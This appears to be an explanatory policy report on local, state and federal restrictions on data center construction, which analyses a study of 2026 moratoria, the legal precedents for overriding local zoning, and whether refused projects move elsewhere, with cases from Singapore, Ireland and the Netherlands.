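The clustering is the study's most robust result, and it held up when Miklian compared counties within the same state and month. It doesn't prove that the announcement caused the restriction, because developers choose when to go public and sometimes do so only after residents have found out and begun to complain.

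### Do restrictions keep data centers from being built?

Miklian then checked whether projects were less likely to start construction if their county had adopted a restriction within six months of the announcement.

| Projects | Total | Started | Cancelled | Neither by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an early restriction in the county | 110 | 18 (16%) | 24 (22%) | 68 (62%) |
| All others | 788 | 370 (47%) | 71 (9%) | 347 (44%) |

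The gap in construction starts is about 31 percentage points, but it may overstate the effect of the restrictions, because most of them are very recent, as are the projects they affect. Developers announced 86 of the 110 projects in 2026, which gave them ten months at most to break ground. A data center announced in August would rarely be under construction by October, regardless of what the county did.

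Miklian therefore compared projects announced in the same month and adjusted for their size, which shrank the gap to 7.9 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 16.8 points fewer starts to 2 points more, so early restrictions may have prevented a substantial share of construction or none at all. There is too little data to tell whether restrictions work, and only 15 of the 110 projects have a full year of follow-up.

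The cancellation rate was more than twice as high where there was an early restriction, which looks like better evidence for the opponents. But the restriction clearly came before the cancellation in only eight of the 24 cases. The two happened in the same month in six cases, and in the other ten the cancellation came first, so the restriction can't have caused it.

That leaves between eight and 14 projects that a restriction might have stopped, or 7 to 13% of the 110. The cancellation rate among the other projects was 9%. The projects with early restrictions had less time to fail, so a similar rate could still mean that restrictions stopped some of them. The restrictions didn't cause the ten early cancellations, but local opponents may have, by driving the developer away before the council voted.

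Construction dates have the same weakness. Of the 18 projects counted as starting despite an early restriction, two began before the restriction and one began after it. Miklian couldn't establish the month construction began for the other 15, so some may already have been under construction when the local government imposed the restriction.

A more basic problem is that he matched projects and restrictions by county, while most zoning power belongs to smaller local governments. Matching the 110 projects with the restrictions in their counties produces 175 pairs. County governments adopted the restriction in only 39 of these, and cities, townships, towns and villages adopted nearly all the others. A city's pause doesn't apply to a project ten miles outside its limits, and even a county's restriction often doesn't apply inside its cities.

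This probably makes restrictions look weaker than they are, because the 110 include projects that no restriction covered. Other problems could make them look stronger. For example, a council may find it easier to pause data centers when the local project is already short of money or power and might well have failed anyway. These data give no good way to tell which bias is bigger.

### Did protests help?

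Miklian found that restrictions were less effective where residents had organized first, the opposite of what he expected. Construction had started on 17 of 71 projects in counties with recorded opposition before the restriction, compared with one of 39 in counties without any. After the same adjustments, the difference was about 19 percentage points, and this time the confidence interval excluded zero.

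Miklian suggests that residents may organize when they see a permit application, and by then a pause on new applications comes too late. Where officials act before anyone protests, the project is probably at an earlier stage and easier to stop. This is plausible, and it would mean that protests partly reflect how far along a project is, not that they make construction more likely.

This result is fragile. A few more construction starts among the 39 projects would shrink the gap considerably, and the counties are sorted only by whether certain databases of protests and local groups recorded any opposition. Miklian had language models check 100 entries from one of these databases against excerpts from their sources. The excerpts fully supported the entry's naming of the group in seven cases and partly in ten.

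Bommarito's team also flagged 234 of the 603 records of restrictions for verification. Their systematic search ran only from May to July 2026, so they probably missed some later restrictions, and some older pauses may have expired without leaving much trace online. The rise in 2026 is far too steep for missing older pauses to explain all of it.

Some of Miklian's conclusions go further than his results. He writes that restrictions in the first six months stop construction more effectively than later ones. His main comparison doesn't test this, because the other 788 projects include some in places that never adopted a restriction as well as some in places that adopted one late. He also writes that one county's restriction strongly affects its neighbors, but his estimate for neighboring counties that share an opposition group is based on five cases, and the effect could be zero.

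He also argues that opponents do better where there is more local news. Reporters covered projects earlier in counties with at least three news outlets, and early coverage gave residents a chance to attend hearings. But it apparently made little difference to what local governments did. Among the counties he could follow for long enough, 11 of 82 with early coverage adopted a restriction in the next five months, compared with 10 of 82 without it.

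### Pauses that exempt the disputed project

A moratorium does not always stop the data center that residents oppose. Birmingham's 180-day pause applies to facilities of 20 megawatts or more whose developers applied after March 3, 2026. Two projects already seeking permits, including an expansion by the developer DC Blox, continue under the old rules, according to Miklian. The pause does give residents time to influence the rules for future data centers.

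Independence, Missouri, has similarly paused new applications for data centers and battery storage, but the pause exempts a large AI data center that the cloud company Nebius had already submitted for review.

Officials have a legal reason to exempt developers that have already applied from a pause. Such a developer may be able to claim a vested right, and a lawsuit could cost a small city more than it can afford. Some officials also want the project and its tax revenue, and pausing only other projects lets them respond to public anger without losing either.

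The Nebius project still counts as one of the 110 with an early restriction. When Miklian removed it, the adjusted gap in construction starts grew from 7.9 to 8.8 points, though the interval still included zero. If other pauses in his data have similar exemptions, restrictions may have a larger effect on the projects they cover than his main estimate suggests.

Campaigns against particular projects can lead to rules about future ones, as in Charlotte, North Carolina. Activists there went door to door in a neighborhood where American Tower was already building a data center, and many residents said they had never heard of the project. In June 2026 the city council unanimously approved a 150-day pause on new data centers (Thomae, 2026, *Data center moratorium fever for NC local governments*). Such a pause does not normally stop a building that is already under construction.

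Most local moratoria are meant to give officials time to write standards, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026). But the resulting mix of local rules makes projects slower and more expensive. Some pauses also last longer than planned. In Miklian's data, local governments had extended 46 restrictions and rescinded six, while 19 had expired. Most of the others are too recent to have reached their end dates.

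Local governments can also write rules that apply to pending projects. In 2024, Diode Ventures sought approval for a $1.5 billion data center in Peculiar, Missouri, and residents organized under the name "Don't Dump Data in Peculiar". The city removed data centers from its zoning ordinance that October, which ended the project.

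## Can a state or the federal government overrule a local decision?

Peculiar, Missouri, could end a $1.5 billion project by rewriting its zoning ordinance because Missouri lets its cities zone. American towns and counties get their powers from their states, and a legislature can usually take those powers back by ordinary law, although some state constitutions make this harder by protecting "home rule". Congress can override both states and towns if it acts within its constitutional powers, such as regulating interstate commerce. Lawmakers have overridden local decisions on gas wells, wind farms and cell towers, but hardly ever on data centers.

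### Gas wells in New York and Texas

Dryden, a town near Ithaca, New York, used its zoning law to ban gas drilling in 2011. A company that had leased land there sued, citing a state law under which New York's rules for the gas industry "supersede" local laws that regulate the industry. In June 2014 the state's highest court ruled 5–2 for Dryden and for Middlefield, another town with a ban. The majority read the state law as covering how companies drill but not where, so a town could ban wells even though it couldn't write its own safety rules for them. The two dissenting judges thought that zoning out an entire industry was a way of regulating it.

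Denton, Texas, had about 280 gas wells inside its city limits when 59% of voters approved a fracking ban in November 2014. The state's oil and gas association and its land office sued almost immediately. Before a court ruled, the legislature passed a law that took most control over drilling away from cities, and Governor Greg Abbott signed it in May 2015. Cities could still regulate effects above ground, such as noise and traffic, but only with "commercially reasonable" rules that didn't amount to a ban. A company resumed fracking in Denton within weeks, and the city council repealed the ban in June.

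The New York court had to interpret an old, ambiguous law, while the Texas legislature wrote a clearer one. New York's legislature could have done the same after the Dryden ruling, but it had little reason to, because most of the state had no gas to drill for and many voters disliked fracking. Texas legislators had more reason to act, because oil and gas taxes support the state budget and landowners all over the state receive royalties.

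The two decisions probably changed the number of wells less than one might expect. New York had not allowed large-scale fracking since 2008, and Governor Andrew Cuomo's administration announced a statewide ban six months after the court's ruling, so towns never used the power they had won. In Texas, the law reopened Denton to fracking, but gas was cheap by then and companies were already drilling less there.

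### Wind and solar farms in Ohio and Michigan

Until 2021 a state board in Ohio approved large wind and solar farms, and counties could not refuse them. That year the legislature allowed county commissioners to ban large wind and solar projects from all or part of a county's unincorporated land. Commissioners can also reject a single project within 90 days of the developer's first public meeting.

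More than 20 of Ohio's 88 counties have since closed at least some of their land. Builders still kept adding solar farms because the law exempted many projects that had already applied to connect to the grid. Construction in the first few years is therefore a poor guide to how many projects the veto will prevent.

Ohio's lawmakers supported local control for some projects but not others. A county in Ohio can refuse a solar farm but not a gas well. The state's supreme court ruled in 2015 that a city could not use its ordinances to block a gas well that had a state permit, and the legislature left that rule in place.

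Michigan instead passed a law in 2023 that lets its utility commission approve large renewable projects over local objections. A township can still decide first if its rules are no stricter than the state's. If it rejects a project that meets those rules, the developer can go to the commission. Democrats had just won control of the governor's office and both legislative chambers for the first time in about 40 years, and had set a target of 100% clean electricity by 2040. Opponents tried to put a repeal on the 2024 ballot but didn't collect enough signatures.

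The Michigan law took effect only in November 2024, and a large solar farm takes years to plan and build, so it is too early to judge the law by the number of finished projects. The law's main effect may be on bargaining, because a township board that knows the state can overrule it has a good reason to settle for better screening or more money instead of voting no.

In Texas, Ohio and Michigan, the party in power decided who should control the sites based on its opinion of the industry. Most legislators also risked little opposition from their own voters. A member from Detroit could vote for wind farms, and one from Houston for gas wells in Denton, without many constituents living next to either.

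### Three federal powers

The 1996 Telecommunications Act left decisions about cell towers with local governments but limited how they could refuse. A town may not effectively ban wireless service, favor one company over a competitor or take an unreasonable time to decide on an application. If a tower meets federal limits on radio emissions, the town may not refuse it because residents fear those emissions. It has to put a refusal in writing and support it with substantial evidence, and the company then has 30 days to sue.

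The Federal Communications Commission later defined "reasonable" as 90 days for adding equipment to an existing tower and 150 days for a new one. In 2013, the Supreme Court upheld its authority to set those limits. The number of American cell sites rose from about 30,000 at the end of 1996 to more than 100,000 four years later. Demand for mobile phones explains most of the increase, but the rules made it much harder for a town to resist.

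Congress took a stronger approach to gas terminals. In the early 2000s, companies wanted to import liquefied natural gas, and people near the proposed terminals worried about fires and explosions. A 2005 law gave FERC, the federal energy regulator, exclusive authority to approve or refuse onshore terminals. Baltimore County, Maryland, tried to use zoning to keep a terminal out of its coastal area, but a federal appeals court struck down the ban in 2008.

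The terminal in Baltimore County still never opened. The 2005 law let states keep their powers under federal clean water, clean air and coastal laws, and Maryland used its clean water powers to refuse the project a water quality certificate. Oregon did much the same to Jordan Cove, a proposed export terminal that FERC approved in 2020, and the developer gave up the next year. Most of the country's export terminals are in Louisiana and Texas, whose governments wanted them.

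The federal government has barely used the third power. The same 2005 law let the Energy Department designate areas where the country urgently needed power lines. FERC could then approve a line there if a state had "withheld approval" for more than a year. The department designated two such areas in 2007, covering parts of the Mid-Atlantic and the Southwest.

Two court rulings then weakened the federal power. In 2009 a federal appeals court ruled that a state which rejects a line has not "withheld" approval, so a state could block federal approval by rejecting a line promptly. In 2011 another court threw out both areas because the department had not consulted the states properly or studied the environmental effects. Congress reversed the effect of the first ruling in 2021 by letting FERC approve a line that a state has refused. FERC finished its new rules in 2024, and the department had narrowed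 its list to three possible areas by the end of that year. From 2005 to the end of 2024, FERC did not approve any line over a state's objection.

Companies used the cell tower rules much more because they could enforce them on their own by suing over a refusal. For a power line, the Energy Department first had to choose an area, angering every state in it, and FERC then had to overrule one of those states. Utilities were also reluctant to seek a federal override of their state commission because the same commission would decide their next rate increase.

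The gas terminals show that federal approval is not enough if the state controls another permit the project needs. Similarly, if a law overrode only county zoning, a data center developer would still need state environmental permits and a power contract.

### Who has tried to override local bans on data centers?

West Virginia has gone furthest in overriding local control. A law that Governor Patrick Morrisey signed in April 2025 stops counties and cities from enforcing zoning, noise, lighting and other land-use rules against data centers that the state certifies as "high impact". The host county keeps 30% of the property tax revenue from these data centers, 50% goes toward cutting the state income tax, and the rest goes to other counties and two state funds.

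A company proposed a gas-fired power plant to run a data center near Thomas and Davis, two small towns in Tucker County. No local zoning board could refuse it, and residents could only comment on the company's heavily redacted application for a state air permit. The state issued the permit in August 2025.

West Virginia is unusual in having gas, coal and few data centers, and its legislature acted before public opinion turned. It is unclear whether the same bill would pass today. By contrast, South Dakota's legislature, also mostly Republican, rejected a moratorium but left local governments free to block data centers, according to an opinion article in the Washington Examiner.

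President Trump has tried to help the industry without overriding local zoning. His order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, July 2025) covers projects that add more than 100 megawatts of demand or cost at least $500 million, among others. It tells agencies to shorten environmental reviews and offer loans, grants and tax incentives. Federal aid that covers less than half of a project's cost will normally not trigger a federal environmental review.

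None of this would have changed the vote in Saline Township, because the approvals that mattered there were local and state. Faster federal reviews matter more for power lines, pipelines and projects that cross federal land.

The order also directs the Interior, Energy and Defense departments to find sites on their own land, including military bases. The Energy Department had asked companies for ideas in April 2025, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and in July it picked four sites, in Idaho, Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee. Local zoning generally doesn't apply on federal land, so building there is the most direct way around a hostile county. But state environmental rules often do apply, and unless the developer builds its own power plant, it still has to deal with the local utility and the state commission.

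Trump has twice proposed leaving data center siting to the states. In December 2025 he ordered his advisers to draft a law that would override state regulation of AI. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), barred them from proposing to override state laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure, other than generally applicable permitting reforms". In March 2026, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development but to respect their zoning laws, including their authority over where AI infrastructure goes.

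An article in Lawfare called this arguably the framework's most notable exception. A zoning ban can delay an AI company more than many state AI laws could, so the most likely reason for the exception is political. Rural Republicans oppose data centers near them by a wide margin, and a president who overrode their county boards would be siding with technology companies against his own voters. The wording of the December order still leaves room for Congress to speed up permits for all large construction projects, including data centers.

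Some Republicans in Congress want stronger protection for local refusals. Axios' *Congress wants in on the data center backlash* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Representative Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania proposed a bill to limit developers' lawsuits against local governments that turn them down. He argued in Ripon Advance's *Bresnahan’s Local Control Protection Act addresses data center development* (2026) that small towns often can't afford to defend such cases. Such a law might have changed the result in Saline, where a lawsuit reversed the township's refusal within five weeks.

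Representative Tom Barrett of Michigan introduced a second bill in August. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act* (2026) would bar federal agencies from overriding state or local siting decisions outside federal land. It would also bar them from making federal money for a data center depend on a state or town giving up its powers. The bill would not bind a later Congress, which could pass a new law. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to FastDemocracy's *HR 10119* (2026). Like every pending bill, it expires when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

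### What could the new Congress do?

Democrats won both houses in November 2026, which makes a federal override of local bans even less likely. Frank Pallone, the New Jersey Democrat in line to lead the Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a national moratorium, according to E&E News' *Data center energy bill hits speed bump*. Any bill to overrule county zoning would probably have to get past him.

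The other proposals that experts describe in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) would add federal restrictions. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would halt construction of AI data centers. Another, which is bipartisan, would keep new facilities of 20 megawatts or more off the grid. A third would make those of 150 megawatts or more pay their grid costs.

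A national halt is unlikely too, because Trump would almost certainly veto it and many Democrats oppose it. *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) quotes Josh Gottheimer, who helps lead House Democrats' work on AI, as saying that a blanket moratorium would "hand AI over to China". Concern about China is also the best argument for a federal override of local decisions, and that argument could become much stronger in a crisis.

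Congress couldn't order a county to issue a permit, because the Supreme Court has held since 1992 that Congress may not make states carry out federal programs. Congress could instead offer a federal permit that replaces the local one, as it did for gas terminals, or adopt rules like those for cell towers. Under cell tower-style rules, a county could still refuse a particular site, but it would have to give written reasons by a deadline and could not ban data centers everywhere in its territory. Those rules would threaten many of the bans and open-ended pauses that local governments adopted in 2026.

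A narrower bill from Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas would exempt data centers with their own off-grid power from federal electricity regulation, and Representative Nick Begich of Alaska introduced a House version in April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Power Rule Exemptions for Data Center Makers Proposed in House* (2026). Developers would still need land with the right zoning.

### States that stop projects towns have approved

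A state can stop a data center that a town wants by withholding one of the permits the project needs. Two governors did this in 2026 without needing a vote in the legislature. To make an unwilling town accept a data center, a state needs a new law.

| | New York legislature's bill | New York governor's order | Oregon's first pause | Oregon's second pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Passed June 4 | July 14 | September 8 | October 9 |
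| Size of data center | 20 megawatts or more | 50 megawatts or more | Any | Any |
| What stops | State permits | State environmental permits that involve judgment | Sale, lease or use of state land | Air and water pollution permits |
| When it ends | After one year | When the state finishes a study | July 1, 2027 | July 2027 |

New York's legislature passed a data center bill that combined a one-year pause with new rules on clean energy, labor and benefits for host communities, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) and DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it when she issued her own, narrower order on July 14. The order cites a sharp increase in demand. By May, requests to connect data centers to New York's grid totaled nearly 12 gigawatts, more than 8 of which had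 joined the queue in 2025.

Hochul's order tells the state environmental department to set aside large data centers' applications for permits that require the department's judgment, such as those for wetlands or air pollution. It does not affect local permits. A data center that needs no such state permit could still go ahead with only its town's approval, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). But few campuses with large banks of diesel generators could avoid needing such a permit. The order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care.

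The order stops any application that the department had not declared complete before July 14, even if the developer already has local approval. The legislature's bill would instead have exempted projects that had started construction. A developer who had laid foundations but was missing one document would have been exempt under the bill but must wait under the order. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) noted that the freeze caught developers who hadn't finished their paperwork.

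Lawyers disagree about how long the pause can last. The law firm Anderson Kill reads the order as giving the state 12 months to finish its environmental study, while another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, says the order sets no deadline. Both agree that the pause lasts until the study is finished, so developers will wait longer if it is late. In a related proceeding on grid connections, the state must hold a technical conference by the end of 2026 and publish a proposal by February 12, 2027.

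Nobody knows yet whether Hochul's order would survive a lawsuit. A governor can usually tell an agency how to do its work, but can't cancel duties that the legislature has given it. New York law sets deadlines for deciding on complete applications, which may be why the order doesn't change them. Developers could argue that Hochul made a new regulation without the required procedure, or that they had a vested right to finish their projects. The second argument would be difficult for a company that never had all its permits. In Maine, the builders of the power line from Quebec won because they had relied on permits they already held.

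Hochul also told the state's development agency to help towns negotiate with developers over local hiring, project labor agreements and community funds. That makes sense if she expects to allow data centers again on stricter terms. New York is willing to overrule towns in some cases. A state office can approve solar farms that local governments have refused, as Heatmap News' *A First-Of-Its-Kind State of Emergency* (2026) mentions.

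### Oregon and Umatilla

On September 8, Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, told agencies to stop approving leases, sales, rights-of-way and other uses of state-owned land for data centers (Porter, 2026, *Gov. Kotek pauses data center projects on state land until 2027*). The legal risk was small because the state owns the land, but most developers could avoid the pause by building on private land.

The second pause was far more serious. In a letter dated October 9, Kotek told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing air and water pollution permits for new or expanding data centers, according to OPB's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026). The regulator also had to stop processing requests from cities and counties to change their own wastewater permits for data centers, so a city couldn't get around the pause by treating a data center's water itself. DCD's *Oregon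 Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* called the pause a de facto moratorium.

Kotek wanted time to read her advisory committee's recommendations and work on new laws in the 2027 session. Amazon, which has more than a dozen very large data centers in two eastern Oregon counties, complained that she had consulted none of the workers, businesses and towns that would be affected. One of its executives said thousands of jobs and billions of dollars in investment could be lost. Amazon has an interest in a high estimate, and a nine-month pause would delay much of that investment rather than end it.

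The city of Umatilla, on the Columbia River, reacted more strongly. In the week of October 20, five of its six city council members voted to declare a state of emergency. More than 20 data center projects are operating or under development there, about a fifth of Oregon's total, according to Heatmap News.

Cities usually do this after a flood or a fire. But Oregon law also allows it for "financial loss", and City Manager Dave Stockdale warned that the pause put millions of dollars in tax revenue at risk. Other staff told the council that the city's reserves were healthy. Those staff were more worried about a bond for a new police station and about delays to the city's long-term plans.

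The declaration can't restart construction by itself because it doesn't let Umatilla issue a state air permit. In practice, it is a step toward a lawsuit. In the resolution, Umatilla asks Kotek to reconsider immediately and authorizes Stockdale to work with lawyers and other affected governments on "administrative and judicial remedies". Heatmap News knew of no other city that had declared an emergency or threatened to sue over a statewide data center pause.

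Saline's board thought outsiders had forced a data center on the township, while Umatilla's council thought the governor had taken one away. Both had less control over their own land than they had assumed. A state pause also treats a city that has depended on data centers for years the same as one that has never wanted any, which is a drawback even if the state has good reasons to study the industry.

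### Will states rescue an unpopular industry?

In September 2026, Christian Britschgi argued in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that data center companies should not expect states to overrule local bans. Supporters of new housing have often asked state legislatures to overrule towns, and this has worked fairly well because neighbors who fight an apartment building have less influence in the state capital than at town hall. Data centers don't have this advantage, since governors who used to welcome them are now restricting them alongside the towns.

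Events in 2026 mostly support him. Long and Webb reported that by July, lawmakers in 15 states, including New York and Maine, had proposed moratoria. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, found that about 11% of 473 recent state and federal bills on data centers would create or increase incentives, down from about 32% of 308 bills in his earlier count. Most bills never pass, and Bernard tracks these for an environmental justice group, but the way he sorted them is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

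Politicians also have reason to fear the issue. Newsweek's analysis of the November elections, which Edwards cites, found that the lawmakers who had pushed hardest for data centers were the most likely to lose their seats. Many of them may have been Republicans who would have lost anyway in a Democratic wave, but other politicians could still conclude that supporting data centers is politically risky.

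The best counterexample is Denton, Texas, where a fracking ban won by 18 points and the legislature canceled it within seven months. Local opposition didn't stop the legislature because the industry had strong allies in the rest of the state. Housing has a similar advantage, since people who can't afford a home live in every district. Most data center companies have construction unions and utilities on their side, but few voters elsewhere in a state would notice if a county refused a campus. Legislators who voted to override that county would anger its residents and please almost none of their own constituents.

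This could change in places where data centers pay for something voters value. West Virginia tied its override to an income tax cut, which gives people in every county a share of the benefit. Other states could try the same, although the host county would then get less compensation for having the data center. Courts can also help developers without legislators having to vote for an unpopular project, as the threat of an exclusionary zoning ruling did in Saline.

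Governors may also prefer to regulate data centers rather than pause them. Tim Profeta, an energy policy expert at Duke University, told Edwards that he wouldn't be surprised if new Democratic leaders paused data centers, but he expected them to look for ways to allow responsible development, as the Democratic governors of Virginia and New Jersey had done. Both governors have announced stricter standards instead of a pause.

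Virginia will be the hardest test of a statewide moratorium. A state senator there proposed a three-year one in October 2026, DCD reported, and the legislature meets in January. Virginia has so many data centers that a pause there would affect far more construction than New York's and hurt more local budgets. Loudoun County gets almost a third of its revenue from data centers, so its supervisors would have much more to lose than Umatilla's city council.

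## Does refusing a site reduce total computing power or move it elsewhere?

When a town refuses a data center, the company can build it elsewhere, build it later or give up. Building it elsewhere leaves total computing power almost unchanged, although a different town gets the noise and the tax revenue. Building it later lowers the total temporarily. Giving up lowers the total permanently only if nobody else replaces the project.

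These outcomes are hard to tell apart at first. A company that loses a site needs months or years to prepare another, so a project that moves is usually also delayed. It may also have a new name, size or developer. If a developer gives up, the cloud company it hoped to serve can rent from a competitor, and the records then show a cancellation even though the computing power exists. Miklian says researchers need to follow projects for longer to learn which moved and which were abandoned.

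### What makes a data center easy or hard to move?

Training an AI model can happen far from the people who will use it, because nobody is waiting for a reply and the company can copy the finished model to other sites. Mughees and colleagues describe a typical training run as thousands of chips working near full power for days or months.

Inference (running the finished model for users) is more sensitive to distance than training is, but often only slightly. Light travels 1,000 kilometers through optical fiber in about 5 milliseconds, so the round trip to a data center that far away adds about 10 milliseconds to an answer that may take several seconds to write. Ordinary cloud services are harder to move because companies often keep copies of their data in several buildings close enough to stay synchronized.

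Power is the main obstacle to moving a data center project. Few places can deliver a gigawatt within a couple of years, and a developer that leaves a site generally can't take its grid connection with it. It also loses the engineering studies and permits, which apply only to that land. The chips can go anywhere, but because so much else is tied to the site, a company is freest to move before it starts building.

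Large developers plan for refusals. The law firm Nixon Peabody's *Data center site selection strategy update* (2026) advises that access to power alone no longer makes a project viable and that developers need to be flexible about sites. A company with three possible sites may lose only a few months if one town says no, but a company that has spent four years getting a power connection for its only site could lose much more.

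### Singapore and Johor

Singapore is the best-known example of displacement. In 2019 its government told the industry that it was temporarily pausing the growth of data centers, which use a lot of land, water and energy, according to the country's Economic Development Board. Data Center Dynamics' *Singapore selects Equinix, Microsoft, AirTrunk, and GDS for 80MW data center trial* reports that companies could still finish facilities that already had approval. By 2021 the country had more than 70 data centers with a capacity of about 1,000 megawatts, according to Rajah & Tann's *Building Green Data Centres* (2022). They used about 7% of its electricity, according to Mingtiandi's *Singapore confirms data centre permit process will kick off next quarter*.

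Singapore ended the pause in 2022 but replaced it with rationing. It awarded about 80 megawatts to four operators in July 2023 (EDB, 2023) and later invited bids for another 200, with a deadline in March 2026 (Mingtiandi, *Singapore launches application process for 200MW of new data centres*). BeBeez later reported that the country had 1,072 megawatts of operating capacity, barely more than in 2021.

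Meanwhile, data centers spread quickly in Johor, the Malaysian state just across the border from Singapore. Johor had almost no data center capacity in 2020 and 397 megawatts in 2024, according to *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), a report by AMRO, a regional economic research office. By the first half of 2026 it had 1,110 megawatts operating and 602 under construction, according to *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction* (Yaacob, 2026). Fortune (2025) gave a higher figure for 2024, more than 1,500 megawatts, which probably included unfinished buildings.

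The region's growth rate can be used to estimate how much of this capacity Singapore would have hosted. Data center capacity in the region has grown by about 17% a year since 2020, according to figures from the property firm JLL posted by TNB, Malaysia's main power company. If Singapore had grown at that rate from 1,000 megawatts at the end of 2021, it would have had about 2,000 by mid-2026, over 900 more than in the later count. That gap is nearly as large as Johor's operating capacity.

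So displacement could explain most of what Johor has built, but this is a generous estimate. Singapore is short of land, so it would probably have grown more slowly than its neighbors even without a pause. AMRO credits the pause with helping Johor, but also credits Malaysia's cheap electricity, plentiful water and acceptability to both American and Chinese companies. Nearly all of Johor's data centers also opened after 2021, when demand for AI was pushing up construction almost everywhere. Developers now plan another 8,542 megawatts there, according to TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026). That is about eight times Singapore's total capacity, so most of it can't be displaced from Singapore.

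A refused project can move easily only while some nearby place still wants it, and Johor has since begun to set limits. It rejected about 30% of data center applications between June and October 2024, mostly because operators hadn't shown that they would use resources sustainably. Developers have asked for 73 million liters of treated water a day, and the state has approved 21 million, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Only 21mil litres per day of treated water approved for data centres* (2026). Gulf Times' *Malaysia’s data centre boom faces scrutiny over power, water, community impact* (2026) reports that Johor also had the country's first protests against a data center in 2026.

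### Dublin and the Netherlands

Ireland restricted data centers' access to the grid rather than to land. In November 2021, its energy regulator told the grid operator, EirGrid, to consider a data center's location and whether it could supply its own power before offering it a connection. Dublin's network was already strained, and EirGrid effectively stopped connecting new data centers there, with no change expected until about 2028.

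Electricity use by Ireland's data centers still rose from about 4 terawatt-hours in 2021 to about 7 in 2024, or from 14% to 22% of the national total, according to the country's statistics office. The limit on new grid connections didn't apply to connections that companies had already secured, and they kept adding servers to the buildings that had them. The limit did stop some later projects. In August 2024, for example, South Dublin's council refused Google permission for another data center, partly because the grid lacked capacity.

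In December 2025 the regulator replaced the informal freeze with conditions. A new data center must have generation or storage nearby that can match its demand, and it must eventually cover 80% of its yearly use with additional renewable electricity from Ireland. It is hard to estimate how much computing power Ireland lost to other countries during the freeze, because companies were expanding across Europe anyway and rarely disclose whether a data center in Madrid or Frankfurt was originally planned for Dublin.

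Amsterdam and neighboring Haarlemmermeer stopped approving new data centers in July 2019. They lifted the pause about a year later, and Amsterdam restricted data centers to certain areas and capped their growth at roughly 670 megawatts through 2030. Dutch data centers' electricity use roughly doubled between 2017 and 2021, to about 3.7 terawatt-hours. Part of that growth was in Middenmeer, about 50 kilometers north of Amsterdam, where Microsoft and Google have large campuses. But Microsoft had chosen Middenmeer years before the pause, so its campus is not an example of displacement.

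Meta planned a data center of about 200 megawatts on 166 hectares in Zeewolde, a farming town east of Amsterdam. The town council approved it in December 2021. A local party that opposed it then came first in the March 2022 elections, and the Dutch Senate asked the government not to sell Meta the state-owned part of the site. Meta suspended the project that month and canceled it in July. The national government had paused very large data centers almost everywhere except Middenmeer and Eemshaven, a port in the far north, and it later made the restriction permanent.

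Meta never built its data center in Zeewolde, but it may have built the same capacity elsewhere. In March 2022 it announced a campus in Talavera de la Reina, Spain. However, Meta had been planning that campus before it gave up on Zeewolde, and it builds in many places at once, so there is no good way to match a lost site with a new one.

### Where did refused American projects go?

Project Blue, a data center planned near Tucson, kept its site after the city refused to annex the land. Pima County had agreed in June 2025 to sell the developer, Beale Infrastructure, 290 acres outside the city limits. Beale wanted Tucson to annex the land so the data center could use city water, and the city council unanimously refused in August, according to AZ Luminaria's *Tucson City Council rejects Project Blue amid intense community pressure* (2025). New Project Media's *Tucson, AZ ends USD 3.6bn AWS-linked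 Project Blue, plans new regulations* reported that Councilwoman Nikki Lee pointed out that Beale had backup sites and that a refusal "places that responsibility elsewhere".

Beale kept the same land instead of moving to a backup site. The county had already approved the rezoning, so the company continued under county rules, according to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025). An application to supply the site with power followed within three weeks of the city's vote. County supervisor Andrés Cano told his followers that it was "designed to bypass our community's will", according to AZ Luminaria. Beale switched to air cooling, which uses far less water, and promised $15 million in community investments, according to AZBEX's *Beale Infrastructure scores 2 wins for projects in Pima County*. Tucson's refusal changed how the data center would cool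 its computers and probably delayed the project by about four months.

*Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026), a report for the climate firm Carbon Direct, still lists the project among 46 canceled, stalled or withdrawn data centers. In 20 of the 46 cases, the developer withdrew before a formal vote. Withdrawing can keep a site available. Google withdrew its Indianapolis proposal minutes before the council's decision, which let it apply again after three months instead of the year it would have had to wait after a denial.

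Other companies have stayed in the same area, as Tract did near Phoenix. Microsoft abandoned a 244-acre site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in 2025. FOX6's *Data center in Caledonia; Microsoft shuts down plans to build* reported that Racine County promised to help the company find an alternative "within Caledonia or elsewhere in our County". Gizmodo's *Microsoft backs off new data center after small Wisconsin town backlash* reported that Microsoft's much larger campus in nearby Mount Pleasant remained on track. Microsoft could put more chips there without announcing a replacement for the Caledonia site.

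Some losses look more permanent. Landowners first approached officials in Prince William County, Virginia, about the Digital Gateway data center project in late 2020, and the county approved the rezonings three years later. After courts voided the rezonings, the developer QTS ended the project in July 2026, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026). Wittenberg (2026) reported in *Two stunning defeats shake Virginia’s data center capital* that another very large campus in the county failed the same week. Amazon has dropped four planned data centers in northern Virginia, and developers will use that land for housing and other buildings, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon bows to local backlash over AI data centers*.

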